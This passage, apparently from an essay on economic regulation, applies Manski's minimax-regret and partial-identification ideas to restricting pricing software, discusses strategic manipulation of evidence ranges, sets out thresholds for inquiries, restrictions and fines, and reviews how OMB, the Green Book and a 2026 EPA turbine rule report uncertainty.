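Manski reports that people readily accept diversified investments but object to diversified treatment of human beings, because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He replies that the principle holds before treatments are randomly assigned, since everyone has the same chance of receiving each one, although it fails afterwards.

This reply is less convincing when the restriction falls on competing firms. A shop that has to limit its pricing software may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both had the same chance of being restricted. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the restriction to whole regions, but residents of different regions would still have unequal protection.

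A weaker restriction on everyone might achieve the same balance. If a measure at three-quarters strength removed three quarters of both the harm and the benefit, its maximum regret in the example would also be 1.5. Effects are rarely so proportional, so the regulator would need to bound the weaker measure's effect too. Manski has studied a similar problem with drug doses. If both effectiveness and side effects increase with the dose, trials of a few doses also bound the effects of the others. In small examples, he found that a doctor using minimax regret would sometimes choose an untested dose.

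### Who gains from a wide range

When a decision depends on the ends of a range, the parties have a reason to influence those ends. A regulator who uses the worst case will restrict a system whenever its upper bound is above zero, so a competitor benefits from preventing harm from being ruled out. Under minimax regret, the company benefits from making large gains to users seem possible. If it could widen the range from [−2, 6] to [−6, 6], the restricted share would fall from 75% to 50%. If the regulator must show that every value in the range is harmful, the company can prevent action by withholding evidence that would raise the lower bound.

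If a party could supply the missing evidence but doesn't, the regulator can assume the value less favourable to that party. The 2025 pricing audit does this when a seller has never tried certain prices. But a company may be unable to produce the evidence, and an innocent one could then face a restriction. The safe tests for procurement are designed to prevent this.

A regulator who uses an average depends less on the extremes but has to choose a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible harms before further evidence is seen. Suppose one official considers all harms from −2 to 6 equally likely. Another thinks there is an 80% chance that the harm is between −2 and 0 and a 20% chance that it is between 0 and 6, with all values within each range equally likely. The expected harm is 2 for the first official and −0.2 for the second, so they make opposite choices, and the audit can't show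 that either is wrong. An official who dislikes regulation could present a political preference as a probability.

The regulator could make this choice visible by publishing the probability at which its decision would change. In the second official's calculation, restriction is better unless the chance that the system is beneficial exceeds 75%. People could then argue about whether a chance that high is plausible. Minimax regret requires no prior, but someone still has to make the political judgment of which assumptions set the range and whether a lost benefit of €1 matters as much as a harm of €1.

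### Inquiries, precautions and fines

A company may object that its conduct would be lawful if the true harm were at the low end of the range. The strength of this objection depends on what the regulator plans to do. Suppose the law prohibits a net harm of more than 1 per user. The table shows one reasonable way to use the bounds, though actual laws may set other conditions.

| Action | What should exceed the limit | Range −2 to 6 | Range 1 to 6 | Range 2 to 6 |
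|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | The upper bound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict temporarily | Neither bound, necessarily; the regulator weighs both | Depends on the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Impose a fine | The lower bound | No | No | Yes |

A regulator can open an inquiry when a breach is only possible, because the inquiry's purpose is to narrow the range of possible harm. A temporary restriction is easier to justify than a permanent one because the regulator can lift it, although users don't recover the benefits they missed. A fine punishes the company for what it has already done, so the regulator should be able to show that every value in the range would be a breach.

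If the harm per user is between 1 and 6, restriction is better for users at every value in the range, but a fine might punish a company whose harm was exactly at the legal limit. If the range is 2 to 6, the regulator could fine the company and base the amount on a harm of 2 per user, the least it can have caused. The bounds are estimates, so the standard of proof determines how certain the regulator must be that the lower bound is above the limit. The European Commission also proceeds in stages under the Digital Services Act, announcing preliminary findings before it decides on a fine.

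### How governments report ranges

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In an executive order, the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague about harms whose probability nobody can quantify with confidence. A regulator faces harms of this kind when an audit produces only bounds.

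Some American guidance calls for ranges. The National Academies describe reporting standards under the Safe Drinking Water Act that call for an expected or central estimate of risk as well as upper-bound or lower-bound estimates. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls for analysts to report expected values along with uncertainty, which they can present as upper and lower bounds. An identified set provides the bounds but no central estimate, so an analyst who reports its midpoint as the expected value has added a prior.

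The Green Book, Britain's guidance on appraising public spending, has moved away from single figures. Under the 2026 edition, decision-makers should consider risk and uncertainty along with costs and benefits, and no single headline metric determines value for money, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. HM Treasury also says officials must not use benefit-cost ratios as "a crude pass/fail test".

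Manski complains that exact predictions are routine in policy analysis and expressions of uncertainty are rare. He calls this "incredible certitude" and distinguishes several forms of it. In the restriction example, an official estimate of 2 per user that everyone accepted without good evidence would be "conventional certitude". If the company published −1 and a consumer group published 5, each based on its own assumptions, these would be "dueling certitudes". Manski blames incentives for this practice, since the public wants simple answers and the scientific community rewards strong findings.

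A wide range can still settle a question. In a draft report, OMB (2003) estimated that major federal rules it had reviewed over ten years brought benefits of $135 billion to $218 billion a year and cost $38 billion to $44 billion. If those ranges are right, the rules together produced a net benefit of at least $91 billion a year, though this doesn't show that any particular rule was worthwhile.

Examples of regulators calculating an identified set and basing a decision on it are hard to find. Manski says that how planners actually cope with uncertainty still needs research. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came fairly close in January 2026, when it issued a rule that tightened emission limits for some new gas turbines and loosened them for others. In its economic analysis, the EPA (2026) estimated that the rule's effect on nitrogen oxide emissions in 2030 would be between a cut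 of 161 tons and an increase of 27 tons. Its yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to between a cut of 765 tons and an increase of 220 tons.

These figures are scenarios, not bounds in the econometric sense. The range assumes that firms will build between two and four high-efficiency turbines, and it leaves out other uncertainties that the EPA acknowledges, such as whether growing demand from data centres will change which turbines firms build. The EPA may not have needed to know whether the net benefit was positive. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health.

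With the same rule, the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health effects of reducing fine particles and ozone. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency said its earlier approach gave the public "a false sense of precision". The analysis for the 2024 proposal had estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million. Mondaq reports that the agency will still quantify emissions while it considers other ways to value them.

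Manski also objects to false precision, but his remedy is to publish the range that the evidence supports. Leaving out the value makes it easy for readers to treat it as zero. For the turbine rule, a credible range might well have included zero, because the estimated change in emissions does. The range would also have shown how large the benefit or harm could be, which a regulator using minimax regret would need to know.
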